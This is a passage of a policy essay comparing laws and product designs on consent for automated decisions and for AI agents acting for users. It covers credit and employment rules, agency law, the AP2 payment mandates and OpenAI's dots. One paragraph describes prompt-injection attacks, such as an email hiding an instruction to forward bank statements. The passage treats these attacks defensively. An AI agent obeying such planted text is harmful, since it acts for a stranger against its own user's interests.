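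The right to opt out has a large exception. National Law Review's *Deadline Approaches for Complying With California Rules on Automated Decision-making Technology* explains that a business need not offer it if people can appeal to a human with the authority to overturn the decision. Most businesses will probably prefer to offer the appeal. A lender that refuses 3,000 of its 10,000 applicants can face at most 3,000 appeals, but all 10,000 could opt out, and it would need staff ready to assess them from scratch. An applicant who distrusts the software can avoid it by opting out, but can appeal only after the software has produced a refusal.

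National Law Review lists a further exception for tools that businesses use only to assess a person's ability to do a job or course when deciding whether to hire or admit them. The tool must work for that purpose and must not discriminate unlawfully. A job applicant could therefore be notified that software will screen their application, but have no way to opt out or appeal to a human.

Lending is on California's list, but the rules will not apply to most refusals of personal loans. The privacy act exempts some data that federal laws already govern, such as the health records mentioned in Mondaq's *California's Automated Decisionmaking Technology Regulations*. It also exempts personal information covered by the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act, the federal financial privacy law. That information includes what people tell a bank when they apply for a home loan. Someone who borrows for a business may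 still have the new rights, because the federal act covers only personal, family and household finance.

### Dismissal by software

A separate California law, the No Robo Bosses Act (SB 947), bars employers from relying solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss employees. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 30 September 2026, according to TechRadar's *California Governor Gavin Newsom signs 'No Robo Bosses Act'*, and it takes effect on 1 July 2027.

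SB 947 requires more of the human reviewer than the privacy rules do. According to National Law Review's *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace*, its requirements apply when an employer relies "primarily" on a system's output. A human must then corroborate the output with the underlying data or other evidence, such as personnel records or witness interviews. If the reviewer cannot do so, the employer may not use the output for the decision. For example, if warehouse software reports that a packer was idle for two hours, a manager with full authority might pass the privacy rules' test by looking through the file and finding the report plausible. Under SB 947, the manager needs supporting evidence, such as scanner records or a supervisor's account, and may discover while looking for it that the scanner was broken.

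The employee learns of the system's role only when told of the dismissal or punishment. The notice must say that the employer relied primarily on the system and that a human corroborated the output, and it must name someone to contact. In 2025, Newsom vetoed a broader bill that would also have covered hiring, promotion and independent contractors and would usually have required notice before use. According to ITPro's *California bans firing by ‘robo boss’*, the governor objected to "unfocused notification requirements" for businesses that use even innocuous tools. The final act is narrower and doesn't require early notice, but it does require employers to find evidence before they dismiss someone on software's advice.

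### Colorado and "materially influence"

Colorado first tried a more ambitious approach, a 2024 law that would have made companies assess and manage the risk that their systems discriminate. The legislature delayed the law, then replaced it before it took effect. Governor Jared Polis signed the replacement, SB 26-189, on 14 May 2026, and it applies to decisions from 1 January 2027. Jones Walker's *The Colorado AI Law You Prepared For Is Gone* (2026) notes that the new law drops the annual impact assessments and the duty of reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination.

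The remaining requirements mostly concern notice and appeal. Operators must give notice before they use a covered system, which they can do with a prominent public posting. If the outcome is adverse, they have 30 days to describe the decision and the system's role in plain language. Adverse outcomes include refusals and significantly worse prices. The person can then correct inaccurate data and ask for a review by a human who has the training and authority to override the system and does not defer to it.

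Two limits weaken these rights. Operators must offer human review only "to the extent commercially reasonable", so a lender could say that reviewing small loans costs too much. People also cannot correct opinions, predictions or scores. An applicant can have a repaid debt removed from the record but cannot demand that the lender change a low score, even one that makes little sense. The applicant's best course is to correct the data and ask for reconsideration.

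The law covers systems that "materially influence" a decision. This is broader than California's test, because software can influence a decision that a human still makes. If a loan officer reads the payslips, talks to the applicant and then refuses the loan partly because of the software's score, the software has not replaced the officer, but it may well have influenced the refusal.

How much influence counts as material is in dispute. On 6 October 2026, the attorney general's department published draft rules that would presume material influence in some circumstances. Under such a presumption, the business generally has to show that the software did not materially influence the decision. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business federation, opposed the presumption. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) asked the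 department to narrow it to the standard in the statute and argued that several of the draft rules go beyond the statute's text.

It seems fairer to presume that a score influenced a lender's decision, and to let the lender rebut this with good records. It is reasonable to worry that this would cover too much, since a system can produce a score that nobody reads. But the lender has the records of how its employees use the score, while a refused applicant has only the refusal letter. If applicants or the state had to prove that the score had influence, a lender could avoid the law by keeping poor records.

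A federal court order may keep the state from enforcing any of this for a while. The AI company xAI sued over the 2024 law in April 2026, and the US Justice Department joined the case on its side. Mondaq's *Colorado AI Law In Flux* reports that the department objected to the required disclosures, among other things, calling them compelled speech. On 27 April, at the request of xAI and the state, a magistrate judge barred the attorney general from enforcing the law until 14 days after the court rules on a request by xAI to block it.

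That request is not yet due, because xAI has 28 days to file it after the attorney general adopts the final rules. *Clock is ticking on Colorado's new AI rules* (Luitel, 2026) reports that the freeze also covers the replacement law and that the rules are due by 1 January 2027, when businesses must start to comply. If the attorney general adopts the rules that day and xAI uses its full 28 days, enforcement could not begin before 12 February, even if the court ruled at once.

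Accounts differ on whether the state can later penalize violations that occur before the freeze ends. Luitel writes that the order protects companies from action over anything they do in that period, which would make the protection permanent. Mondaq describes only a pause, after which the state might still pursue earlier violations. The difference matters because people cannot sue under this law, and only the attorney general can enforce it, with fines of up to $20,000 per violation.

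### Canada's levels and Australia's policies

Canada makes the human's role depend on the stakes. Under its *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, a system's impact level determines whether a human in the federal department must make the final decision:

| Level | Effects of the decision | Who may make the final decision |
|---|---|---|
| I | Little or none; reversible and brief | The system |
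| II | Moderate; probably reversible and short-term | The system |
| III | High; hard to reverse and ongoing | A human |
| IV | Very high; irreversible and perpetual | A human |

A bank can avoid Article 22 of the GDPR by adding a human reviewer. A Canadian government department cannot avoid Canada's directive this way, because the directive also covers systems that only support an official's decision. For the most serious decisions, the department must involve a human anyway. The directive does not apply to private banks, though, so it would not help a borrower who was refused a loan.

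Australia requires much less of operators. From 10 December 2026, organisations covered by its Privacy Act must say in their privacy policies what kinds of decisions computer programs make and what kinds of personal information the programs use. This applies to decisions that could reasonably be expected to significantly affect someone's rights or interests. It still applies when an employee makes or signs off on the decision, if a program does something "substantially and directly related" to making it.

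The new duty does not entitle individuals to a notice, an explanation or an appeal. In the Robodebt scheme, Deanna Amato could have learned from a privacy policy that the government used software to calculate debts, but not that the software had calculated one for her.

### One refused loan in four places

In the first of the five cases, the home-loan application, much depends on what the employee does. Suppose the bank's own software gives the applicant a low score. An employee might confirm the refusal without looking at anything else, or might study the whole application, have the authority to approve it, and still refuse partly because of the score.

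| Law | The employee only confirms | The employee really reviews | What the applicant can get | Exemptions and delays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU: GDPR | Covered | Outside Article 22 | Explanation, human intervention, a chance to contest | No general exemption for banks |
| EU: AI Act | Covered | Covered | Notice of the system; explanation of the decision | Notice from December 2027; unchanged older systems exempt |
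| UK: Data (Use and Access) Act | Covered | Outside the rules on automated decisions | Information, human intervention, a chance to contest | No general exemption for banks |
| California: privacy rules | Covered in principle | Outside the rules | Notice before; opt-out or human appeal; explanation on request | Most personal and home loans exempt |
| Colorado: SB 26-189 | Covered | Probably covered | Notice before; description within 30 days; correction; human review if commercially reasonable | Enforcement frozen; fraud and money-laundering checks excluded |

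The exclusions in Colorado's row could matter to this applicant (National Law Review, *Colorado Rewrites Its AI Law Before It Takes Effect*, 2026). If the bank's software flags the application as possible fraud and stops it, the applicant may get no notice under SB 26-189, even though a false fraud flag can do more damage than a low score. In both American states, the applicant can still demand the reasons that federal credit law requires.

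None of these laws lets the applicant veto the refusal. Until the AI Act's duties take full effect, they also leave a gap in Europe, because an applicant whose file an employee really reviewed has no right under Article 22 to contest the result. EU credit law partly fills that gap. Under the Mortgage Credit Directive, a lender that refuses a home loan must tell the applicant without delay and, where applicable, say that the decision was based on automated processing.

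The revised Consumer Credit Directive, which EU member states had to apply from 20 November 2026, gives rights to applicants for ordinary consumer credit. If a credit assessment "involves" automated processing of personal data, the applicant can demand an explanation, respond to it and ask the lender to review both the assessment and the refusal. These rights apply even if an employee makes the final decision. The directive doesn't cover loans secured by a mortgage, so in this respect people refused a mortgage have weaker rights under EU law than people refused ordinary consumer credit.

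## The case for permission given in advance within limits

Most laws on automated decisions deal with organisations that make decisions about people, such as a bank that refuses a loan. Software can also make decisions on a person's behalf, as when a program finds a flight and pays for it with its user's money, at the user's request. The user is then usually the person most affected, and wants to hand off the work.

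Supporters of the fourth view would let the user approve a class of future decisions in advance, within stated limits. They point out that people have long let brokers and lawyers act for them on such terms, often with far more at stake than an air fare. The safeguards are a clear grant of authority, loyalty to the person who gave it, and a report afterwards.

### What a broker may choose

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees American brokerage firms, distinguishes between choosing an investment and carrying out an order. If a customer tells a broker to buy 100 shares of a named company, the broker can choose the time and price without written authority, because the customer has already decided what to buy and how much. If the customer instead says "put $10,000 into something safe", the broker would be choosing the security. FINRA's *3260. Discretionary Accounts*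 requires the customer to authorize this in writing beforehand and to name the individuals who may use that authority. The firm must also accept the account in writing.

Even a broker's freedom to choose the time and price of a trade normally ends with the business day on which the customer gave it. A customer who wants it to last longer must say so in a signed and dated instruction. Without this limit, a broker could act on Monday's phone call on Thursday, after bad news about the company had changed the customer's mind.

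The firm must also approve each discretionary order promptly in writing and review discretionary accounts often, looking for trades that are too large or too frequent for the customer's means. These reviews matter because brokers who are paid a commission on each trade earn more by trading more. If a broker makes 100 trades a year at $40 each in a $50,000 account, the customer pays $4,000, and the investments have to gain 8% before the customer makes anything. Each trade could be within the written authority, so checking trades one at a time would miss the problem. The weakness is that the firm doing the checking may earn money from the same commissions.

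FINRA lets a firm treat silence as consent in one narrow case. The firm may move many customers at once from one money market fund (a low-risk fund often used for spare cash) to another, for example when funds merge. It must first send them a table of the fees, a comparison of the funds' objectives and a prospectus, then wait at least 30 days for objections. This is level 6 of the 1978 scale, applied to a low-stakes decision.

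### What a lawyer leaves to the client

The American Bar Association's *Model Rules of Professional Conduct*, on which American states base their own rules for lawyers, divide decisions between client and lawyer. Under Rule 1.2, the client sets the objectives, and the lawyer consults the client about the means. The client decides whether to settle a civil case. In a criminal case, the client decides how to plead, whether to give up a jury trial and whether to testify. Lawyers choose most of the tactics, such as which objections to raise, though the official comment expects them to defer to clients on expense and on harm to other people.

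Rule 1.4 requires lawyers to keep clients reasonably informed. Whether a lawyer must consult before acting depends on how important the step is and whether there is time. A lawyer who has seconds to object to a question in court can explain the objection later.

Clients can also give permission in advance, even for decisions that belong to them. A client might tell the lawyer to accept any settlement above $80,000 without calling. But the lawyer may rely on this permission only until circumstances materially change, and the client can withdraw it at any time. If a new witness doubles the value of the claim, the lawyer has to ask again. This rule addresses the worry about outdated permission in the case of Jane, whose defibrillator kept a setting from before her cancer.

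In *McCoy v. Louisiana* (2018), the U.S. Supreme Court considered whether a lawyer could overrule his client on the objective of the defense. Robert McCoy, charged with murdering three members of his estranged wife's family, insisted that he had been out of the state. His lawyer, Larry English, thought the evidence was overwhelming and told the jury that McCoy had killed them, hoping to save him from the death penalty. The jury sentenced McCoy to death anyway. The Supreme Court ordered a new trial because a defendant may insist on maintaining his innocence, even if his lawyer reasonably believes that admitting guilt offers the best chance of avoiding execution.

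The court had reached a different result in *Florida v. Nixon* (2004), where the lawyer explained a similar plan several times and the client never answered. A lawyer can therefore go ahead if the client is asked and doesn't respond, but not if the client refuses.

The line between objectives and means is harder to draw than the rules suggest. Justice Samuel Alito, dissenting in *McCoy*, pointed out that English had admitted the killings but disputed the intent required for first-degree murder. On that reading, English chose a line of defence without conceding guilt of the crime charged. Users of software agents will face the same difficulty. The choice of airline is a means for most travellers, but it is part of the objective for someone who refuses on principle to fly with a particular company.

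### Authority, loyalty and the duty to report

Both professions apply agency law, the more general rules for anyone who acts on behalf of another person, called the principal. The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006) summarises the American version. An agent has actual authority to do something if the agent reasonably believes, from what the principal has said or done, that the principal wants it done. That authority covers whatever is necessary or incidental to the task.

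An assistant whose employer asks for a laptop costing up to $1,200 may pay for delivery, which is incidental to the purchase, but probably not for a three-year insurance plan. If the employer mentions over lunch that the project the laptop was for is cancelled, the assistant's authority to buy it ends, because the assistant can no longer reasonably believe that the employer wants it. The assistant must have that reasonable belief when acting, so an old instruction isn't enough.

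Agents must also make a reasonable effort to tell the principal facts they would want to know or that are material to the task. If the assistant learns that a better model will go on sale next week at the same price, the employer should hear about it before the purchase.

The duty of loyalty bars an agent from taking a payment from the seller or acting for the other side unless the principal agrees after hearing the material facts. The principal can agree in advance to a specified type of transaction if it is likely to come up in the ordinary course of the work.

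These duties do not transfer automatically to software. The *Restatement*'s commentary treats a computer program as a tool of the person who uses it, not as an agent in the legal sense. A program cannot owe loyalty or be sued for disloyalty. Supporters of advance permission need to place those duties on the company that provides the program, by contract or by statute. Otherwise, the comparison with brokers and lawyers holds for the grant of authority but not for much of what makes that grant safe.

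### How payment software records permission

Payment systems generally assume that a human clicks "buy" on a trusted website. The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), an open standard announced by Google Cloud, is for purchases where software does this instead. It is designed to show merchants that the user authorized the software to make the purchase, and to leave evidence of who is accountable if something goes wrong.

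AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* sets out two modes. In the direct mode, the user sees the final purchase and explicitly approves both the items and the payment. In the autonomous mode, the user gives permission in advance by signing a set of limits, and the shopping agent completes a purchase that fits them.

The signed documents are called mandates. A Checkout Mandate shows the merchant what the agent may buy, and a Payment Mandate shows the payment companies what the agent may pay for. Each is "open" while it contains only limits and "closed" once it refers to a particular purchase. AP2's *Life of a Transaction*, which describes an earlier version, uses the older names Cart Mandate for the user's approval of a final basket and Intent Mandate for the advance permission.

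The earlier documentation gives the example of a user who wants a pair of shoes once the price drops below $100. Under version 0.2, such a purchase could go as follows:

1. On Monday, the user signs open mandates for one pair of a particular shoe in a particular size, at a total of no more than $100 including delivery. The mandates expire on Friday night and contain a key that ties them to this shopping agent.
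2. On Tuesday, the agent finds the shoes for $94 plus $9 delivery. The total is $103, so a payment request would fail the check against the user's limits.
3. On Thursday, another shop offers them for $88 plus $7 delivery, or $95 in total. The agent signs closed mandates for this purchase and presents them together with the open ones.
4. The merchant checks the items against the limits, and the company that holds the user's card details checks the payment. Each side returns a receipt.

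If the user had capped the price of the shoes but forgotten to include delivery, Tuesday's offer would have passed. In the direct mode, the user would have seen the $95 total on Thursday and approved it before paying.

Several of the protocol's rules guard against failures by the agent. The user signs on a screen run by ordinary code rather than a language model. Ordinary code also checks the limits, so whether a payment passes does not depend on a language model reading "$100" correctly. The agent may not present a second purchase under the same open mandate unless it has received a rejection of the first, so permission to buy one $100 pair of shoes cannot be used to buy five. AP2 also recommends the shortest expiry time that lets the agent finish, much as FINRA's time-and-price discretion lapses overnight.

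The shoe purchase resembles the milder kind of discretion in broking, since the user has fixed the item and the quantity. A request for "something nice for my sister's birthday" would also let the agent choose the item, and the signed limits would protect the user much less. The protocol also doesn't specify how the agent turns a spoken request into the wording of a mandate, or how banks and merchants should settle a dispute. Although a mandate is good evidence of what the user signed, it is weaker evidence that the user understood it.

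### What OpenAI's agents may do alone

Consumer products mostly use simpler settings. OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* describes four permission levels for apps that a user connects to ChatGPT, such as email or a calendar.

| Setting | Reading information | Low-risk changes | Higher-risk changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always ask | Asks | Asks | Asks |
| Allow read actions | Goes ahead | Asks | Asks |
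| Allow low-risk actions | Goes ahead if low-risk | Goes ahead | May ask or refuse |
| Allow all actions | Goes ahead | Goes ahead | Goes ahead if supported |

The last setting isn't in the standard account-wide menu, though it may be available for a single app or account. OpenAI says an action may need extra review if it affects another service, exposes sensitive information or is hard to undo. These criteria are close to the features that make a decision high-stakes. OpenAI's examples include deleting a file, changing security settings, making a purchase and sending an email, although most emails are harmless. A user's saved "always allow" doesn't override the company's safety protections, and the system sometimes refuses an action instead of asking.

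Such settings matter more for Dots, the always-on personal agents that OpenAI launched on 29 September 2026. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026), users set a dot's goal, link it to the relevant apps and decide which steps it may take on its own. Engadget's *Dots are OpenAI's new personal agents* reports that dots use ChatGPT's existing app controls and have built-in rules on when to ask, and that users can add their own rules. When a dot does unrequested background research, it can only read, not send messages or change anything in the user's apps.

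Purchases still require the user's approval each time. In November, OpenAI added ChatGPT Wallet, which lets dots pay with a saved card, at first only for some American subscribers. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI launches ChatGPT Wallet, allowing AI agents to shop and pay*, the user sees the merchant, items, total and card, then confirms with a face or fingerprint scan. OpenAI plans to let users set rules in advance by spending limit, product category and period, but the first release doesn't include this option. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Introduces ChatGPT Wallet With Visa, Mastercard, Amex* adds that advance authorization will come with further safeguards. In AP2's terms, Wallet started in the direct mode and is meant to move towards the autonomous one.

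Tom's Guide's *7 rules you should give your ChatGPT Dot before letting it loose* notes that a dot can also make approved purchases with cards already saved on merchants' websites. The article recommends a single rule that covers all spending, whatever the payment method.

OpenAI has been reducing how often its AI agents, called dots, ask for permission. Chaco Prensa's *OpenAI busca ampliar su nuevo asistente dots* (2026) reports that Alexander Embiricos, who leads OpenAI's product team for businesses, said in October that users had criticised the cautious early settings, under which dots asked for permission constantly, and that the company needed to build much finer controls. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Wants to Connect Dots AI Agent to New Users* (2026) reports that OpenAI announced on 2 December that dots were now less likely to ask for permission a user had already given, but still checked before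 important actions. Supporters of advance permission would welcome the change, since people who get too many requests may stop reading them. But it relies more on the dot to judge whether an earlier permission covers a new action.

Reporting after an agent acts has also improved. Engadget's *OpenAI brings its Dots personal agents to users* describes a new activity view that shows what a dot is doing, what it is monitoring and what it has finished, and lets users stop tasks. Agency law requires more of a human agent, who must volunteer important facts without waiting for the principal to look for them.

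Other companies set different limits. Mistral's *Safety and approvals* says that Work, the French company's agent, stops before any action that creates, modifies, sends, posts or deletes something in a connected app. Users can then approve that one action or choose "Always allow" for actions of that kind. xAI's *Use Grok Bot* says that Grok Bot runs most actions without asking, after an automatic review, but requests approval for any action that matches one of the user's "Ask first" rules. A new user who never opens the settings will therefore have to approve many more actions with Work than with Grok Bot.

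Organisations can set more exact limits. OpenAI's *Workspace agents security overview* (2026) explains that shared agents for businesses need human approval by default for actions that change data, and that builders can restrict the details of an action. For example, a builder could allow an agent to send emails only to addresses within the company. Ordinary code can enforce such a limit more easily than it can enforce an instruction to "be careful with emails".

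### When the limits are loose

Critics object that people are bad at describing what they want. Suppose a user tells an agent to book a flight to London for under $300. The agent books one for $240 that leaves at 5 a.m. from an airport two hours away, excludes luggage and cannot be refunded. The booking respects every limit the user stated, but the user would never have chosen it. Tom's Guide notes that an agent could also treat a $100 budget for a coffee maker as an instruction to buy one when the user only wanted to compare prices.

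Supporters can answer that actual authority depends on what the agent could reasonably believe the user wanted. A human assistant who booked that flight for an employer could not easily defend it by pointing to the price. The user's words set the outer limit, and common sense rules out many actions within it. A good agent asks when a request is ambiguous and there is time. AP2's earlier version similarly let a merchant require the user to come back and confirm if the merchant was unsure it could meet the request.

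This answer is only partly convincing. Signed limits have the advantage that ordinary code can check them, unlike what an agent could reasonably believe. A user can add limits for luggage, airports and refunds, but only after thinking of them. The better protection for a loosely worded request is probably to restrict advance permission to purchases the user can cancel, and to ask about the rest. For a non-refundable flight, one question before payment takes the user a few seconds and prevents the worst mistakes.

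Someone other than the user may also try to change the limits. OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent* warns of "prompt injection" attacks, in which text on a website or in an email contains hidden instructions for the agent. An email might tell it to forward the user's bank statements. xAI states that text from emails or web pages does not count as the user's request. This follows agency law, in which authority comes from the principal and a stranger cannot enlarge it. The rule is harder to enforce than to state because the agent has to read the stranger's text to do its work.

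### Whom the agent works for

A broker who earns commissions has a reason to trade too much, and a company that provides a shopping agent may have a reason to prefer some shops. OpenAI's earlier Instant Checkout, launched in September 2025, let people buy from some merchants inside ChatGPT. MacRumors' *You Can Now Buy Stuff Directly in ChatGPT* (2025) reports that merchants paid a small fee on each completed purchase. OpenAI said it did not favor these products in its results. But when several merchants sold the same item, ChatGPT ranked them partly by whether they offered Instant Checkout, along with price, quality and availability. OpenAI said this improved the user's experience.

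Both statements could be true, since a quick checkout is convenient. But a user couldn't tell whether a shop came first because of its convenience or because of the fee. ChatGPT Wallet avoids this conflict for now, because OpenAI takes no cut of the purchases. Engadget's *You can now tempt fate and give your banking information to ChatGPT* (2026) predicts that this will change.

Advance permission makes the conflict worse. A user who approves each purchase sees the shop and the price, and may remember a cheaper shop. With a signed $100 limit, the same user might get shoes for $95 from a shop that pays a fee and never find out that another shop sells them for $89. The purchase is within the limit, so it passes the merchant's and the wallet's checks.

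Supporters reply that agency law solved this problem by requiring agents to disclose such payments and get the principal's consent to them. A provider could tell the user which merchants pay it, and how much, before the user signs any limits. Disclosure alone seems too weak, for the same reason that FINRA does not rely on the customer's signature to prevent excessive trading. Someone also needs to examine many purchases together to check whether the agent chooses merchants that pay the provider more often than price and quality would explain. An outside auditor would be more credible than the provider, which benefits from the fees as a brokerage firm benefits from commissions.

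### Whether software can consent to data use

An agent that books travel or compares insurance will meet requests to use its user's personal data, such as the cookie banners on European websites. Advance permission would let it answer them all. But consent under the GDPR must be informed, specific, freely given and unambiguous, and the person must express it by a clear statement or action. A box that the website has already ticked does not count.

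Morel and Fischer-Hübner (2023), in *Automating privacy decisions*, classify privacy tools by the kind of decision involved and how much of it is automated. They conclude that fully automated decisions almost always conflict with the legal requirements, but partly automated ones can comply. A browser extension that accepts every cookie banner is fully automated, because its user does nothing for any particular website. A privacy assistant that suggests settings based on someone's past choices and waits for their approval is partly automated.

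Refusing is easier to automate than agreeing. The GDPR expressly allows people to exercise their right to object by automated means. Global Privacy Control, a browser signal that tells websites not to share the user's data, is enforceable in California. Morel and Fischer-Hübner point out that such a signal could not serve as consent in the EU, because it works by opting out and involves no affirmative act. An agent could therefore refuse optional data uses on its own and bring the user only the requests it would recommend accepting.

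Supporters of this view can add that many transactions need no consent under the GDPR. Consent is one of six legal grounds for using personal data, and another covers data necessary for a contract. An airline needs the passenger's name to issue a ticket and can use it on that ground, so the agent can supply it without anyone's consent. Consent is needed for extras such as tracking for advertising, which most users would be content for the agent to refuse.

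That leaves cases where the user wants to say yes and the law requires explicit consent, for example to the use of health data. A signed mandate that names the data, the recipient and the purpose might come close to what the GDPR requires. An instruction to "share whatever is needed to get me cheap insurance" would not, because it is neither specific nor informed. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed requiring websites to accept machine-readable signals of consent as well as refusal, which would allow more automation. But a general signal would still fit poorly with a requirement that people know what they are agreeing to.

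### People who never gave permission

Users can give permission only for their own data, but an agent with access to someone's email also reads what friends, relatives and colleagues have written. Privacy International's *Do early steps into agentic AI respect our needs for privacy* questions OpenAI's assurance that "you're always in control" of its earlier ChatGPT agent, asking what happens to the data of a user's family or employer. It also notes that OpenAI ultimately leaves the trade-offs to the user. Chaco Prensa mentions similar criticism of Muse, Meta's personal agent, for building profiles of users' relatives and friends.

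A woman who emails her brother about her diagnosis has agreed to let him read it but not to let his agent remember it, and she may not know that he has an agent. Tom's Guide suggests that users tell their dot not to include sensitive details about other people in messages and forms without asking. That instruction protects her only if her brother thinks to give it, and the dot would still ask him rather than her. According to the same article, a privacy instruction does not restrict what the dot can access, and users cannot currently delete individual memories from it.

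Supporters answer that a principal has never been able to authorise an agent to wrong somebody else. A lawyer may not lie to the other side even if a client wants it, and an agent who harms a stranger is liable even when following orders. Supporters argue that protections for outsiders therefore belong in law and in the product's fixed rules, where the user's permission cannot remove them. EU data protection law already partly does this, since it exempts what individuals do for purely personal purposes but not the companies that provide the means to do it.

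Businesses that deal with agents can also protect themselves. Delta and United Airlines do not let AI agents make purchases, according to Engadget, so an agent cannot buy a ticket on their websites even within limits the traveller has signed. The sister cannot protect herself this way, and neither can a cyclist in the path of a driverless car whose owner has accepted the manufacturer's terms. Someone other than the user has to set any limits that protect them.

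## The case for collective approval

Under the fifth view, an ethics committee, a regulator or a legislature approves general rules, such as how self-driving cars should brake and swerve, on behalf of people who cannot be asked individually. A cyclist can influence that rule as a citizen but cannot veto it.

A committee may accept risks that its members will never face, so the case for collective approval depends on the conditions attached to it. Research ethics has some of the most detailed conditions.

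### Research without individual consent

American researchers normally need informed consent from the people they study. The federal regulation 45 CFR 46.116 lets an institutional review board waive it. Such a board has at least five members, including someone who is not a scientist and someone with no other tie to the institution. It must find that:

- the research involves no more than minimal risk, roughly what people meet in daily life or in routine examinations;
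- the researchers could not practicably do the study without the waiver;
- if they want data that identifies people, they could not practicably use anonymous data instead;
- the waiver will not harm participants' rights and welfare;
- participants will get relevant information afterwards, where appropriate.

Suppose a hospital wants to use 50,000 old records to check whether its sepsis alert reacts later for some ethnic groups. Many of those patients have moved or died, and those who answer a letter asking for consent may differ from the rest. A board could reasonably waive consent for this study. It should still require consent for a trial of two chatbots on 60 patients who visit the clinic every week, because the researchers could ask each patient in person.

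Most emergency trials involve far more than minimal risk, so they need a different rule. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates drugs and devices in the US, adopted one in 1996 (21 CFR 50.24). It applies only if patients' lives are in danger, existing treatments are unproven or unsatisfactory, and taking part could benefit the patients directly. Patients must also be too ill to consent, the treatment must be too urgent to wait for a representative's consent, and researchers must have no reasonable way to identify likely patients beforehand. Researchers must still try to reach a representative or relative while the treatment can work, and a relative may object to the patient taking part.

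The rule also requires consultation with representatives of the communities where the trial will take place and from which the patients will come. The plans, risks and expected benefits must be publicly disclosed to those communities before the trial starts, and the results must be made public afterwards. An independent committee monitors the data during the trial. Residents do not vote on the trial, and the board can approve it even if some of them oppose it.

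A trial of PolyHeme, a blood substitute, showed why it matters to apply these conditions strictly. From about 2004 to 2006, American ambulance crews gave it to badly bleeding patients who could not consent. Residents could object in advance by wearing a bracelet, but this protected only those who had heard of the trial. Critics objected more to the hospital stage, when patients could continue to receive PolyHeme even though real blood was available. They argued that the exception no longer applied in hospitals because a satisfactory treatment existed. About 13% of the PolyHeme patients died within 30 days, compared with about 10% of the others, a difference that could be due to chance.

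The pattern in the two regulations also makes sense for automated decisions. They allow a decision without asking people only when asking is impracticable, not merely tedious, and they require more publicity and outside scrutiny before a rule takes effect if it exposes people to more danger.

### Who sets the car for an unavoidable crash

Road traffic raises the same problem but has no equivalent of a hospital's review board. In a small online poll that Millar cites, the Open Roboethics initiative asked people to imagine a car nearing a narrow tunnel when a child falls into its path. The car can hit the child or swerve into the wall and kill its passenger. 64% wanted the car to go straight on, though participants disagreed about whether passengers or lawmakers should decide.

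*The Social Dilemma of Autonomous Vehicles* (2016), by Jean-François Bonnefon, Azim Shariff and Iyad Rahwan, found that people's moral judgments can conflict with their own preferences as buyers. It reports six online surveys of almost 2,000 Americans. In one, 76% thought it more moral for a self-driving car to sacrifice its passenger than to kill ten pedestrians. But participants preferred to buy a car that protected its passengers. They also rated their likelihood of buying a self-driving car at 21 out of 100 if the government required it to make such sacrifices, compared with 59 if it did not.

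If automated cars are safer than human drivers, a strict rule could lead to more deaths by putting buyers off. The participants were answering questions about imaginary cars, and real buyers may care more about price than about a crash they don't expect to have. Still, a regulator has to consider whether people will use the cars.

*The Ethical Knob* (2017), by Giuseppe Contissa, Francesca Lagioia and Giovanni Sartor, proposes a dial that lets passengers choose how a self-driving car weighs their lives against other people's, from altruistic through impartial to egoistic. The argument is partly legal. Some legal systems do not punish a driver who kills someone else to save their own life in an emergency. That defence fits badly when a programmer wrote the same choice into software months earlier, while in no danger. The dial returns the choice to the person whose life is at stake. But a passenger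 who sets it at home is in no danger either, and has plenty of time to consider the people the car might kill.

In *Autonomous Cars*, also from 2017, Jan Gogoll and Julian Müller argue for one mandatory setting. They think personal settings would create a prisoner's dilemma, in which each person gains by choosing selfishly, whatever the others do, but everyone ends up worse off than if all had cooperated.

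In an example with invented numbers, Anna and Ben own the only two cars on an island. Anna's own car gives her a yearly risk of death of 3 in a million if she makes it altruistic and 1 in a million if she makes it selfish. Ben's car adds 2 in a million to her risk if it is altruistic and 6 in a million if it is selfish. Ben faces the same risks from his own car and from Anna's. The table gives each person's total risk per million.

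| | Ben chooses altruistic | Ben chooses selfish |
|---|---|---|
| Anna chooses altruistic | Anna 5, Ben 5 | Anna 9, Ben 3 |
| Anna chooses selfish | Anna 3, Ben 9 | Anna 7, Ben 7 |

Anna lowers her own risk by 2 if she chooses the selfish setting, whatever Ben does, and Ben can reason the same way. They each end up with a risk of 7, when they could have had 5 if both had chosen the altruistic setting. Both therefore have reason to vote for a law that makes the altruistic setting compulsory.

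The result depends on the selfish setting adding more risk for the other person than it removes for the owner, here 4 against 2. If it added only 2, both would face a risk of 5 in either case, so a mandatory setting would not help them. Crashes in which a car must hit one person or another are probably too rare to give reliable figures.

A stronger argument for collective approval is that the settings also affect Clara, who lives on the same island and only cycles. If each car adds as much to her risk as to the other owner's, she faces a risk of 4 in a million when both cars are altruistic and 12 in a million when both are selfish. Even if selfish settings suited Anna and Ben, it would be hard to explain why they should decide this for Clara, who has no dial of her own.

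In June 2017, an ethics commission appointed by Germany's transport minister issued 20 rules for automated driving. The rules put human life before animals and property. In an unavoidable accident, cars may not choose between people by age, sex, or physical or mental condition. People who create the risks of traffic must not sacrifice those who are not involved, which seems to rule out a setting that would protect a car's passengers by steering it into someone on the pavement.

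The rules also forbid offsetting victims against one another, but they say that programming a car to reduce the number of injuries in general may be justifiable, which is in some tension with that ban. The commission thought that real dilemmas between one life and another depend too much on the situation for a standard answer, and it wanted an independent public body to collect the lessons from accidents. In 2021 the German parliament put the commission's ban on weighing people by personal characteristics into its law on autonomous driving.

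### Whether a device stands in for its user or for society

Millar argues for user choice by treating a device as a proxy for its user. Thoma (2022), in *Risk Imposition by Artificial Agents*, asks how we know whom a device represents, and calls this the moral proxy problem. The device could represent the individual who would otherwise have made the decision, such as a driver, or those who control many devices at once, such as a manufacturer or a regulator acting for society.

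As Thoma points out, the complaint that mandatory settings are paternalistic holds only if they take away a choice that was legitimately the user's. Jane's defibrillator acts on her own body, so a doctor who imposes a setting takes over her decision. A car's swerve also changes the cyclist's risk, and nobody has shown that this part of the decision belonged to the car's owner.

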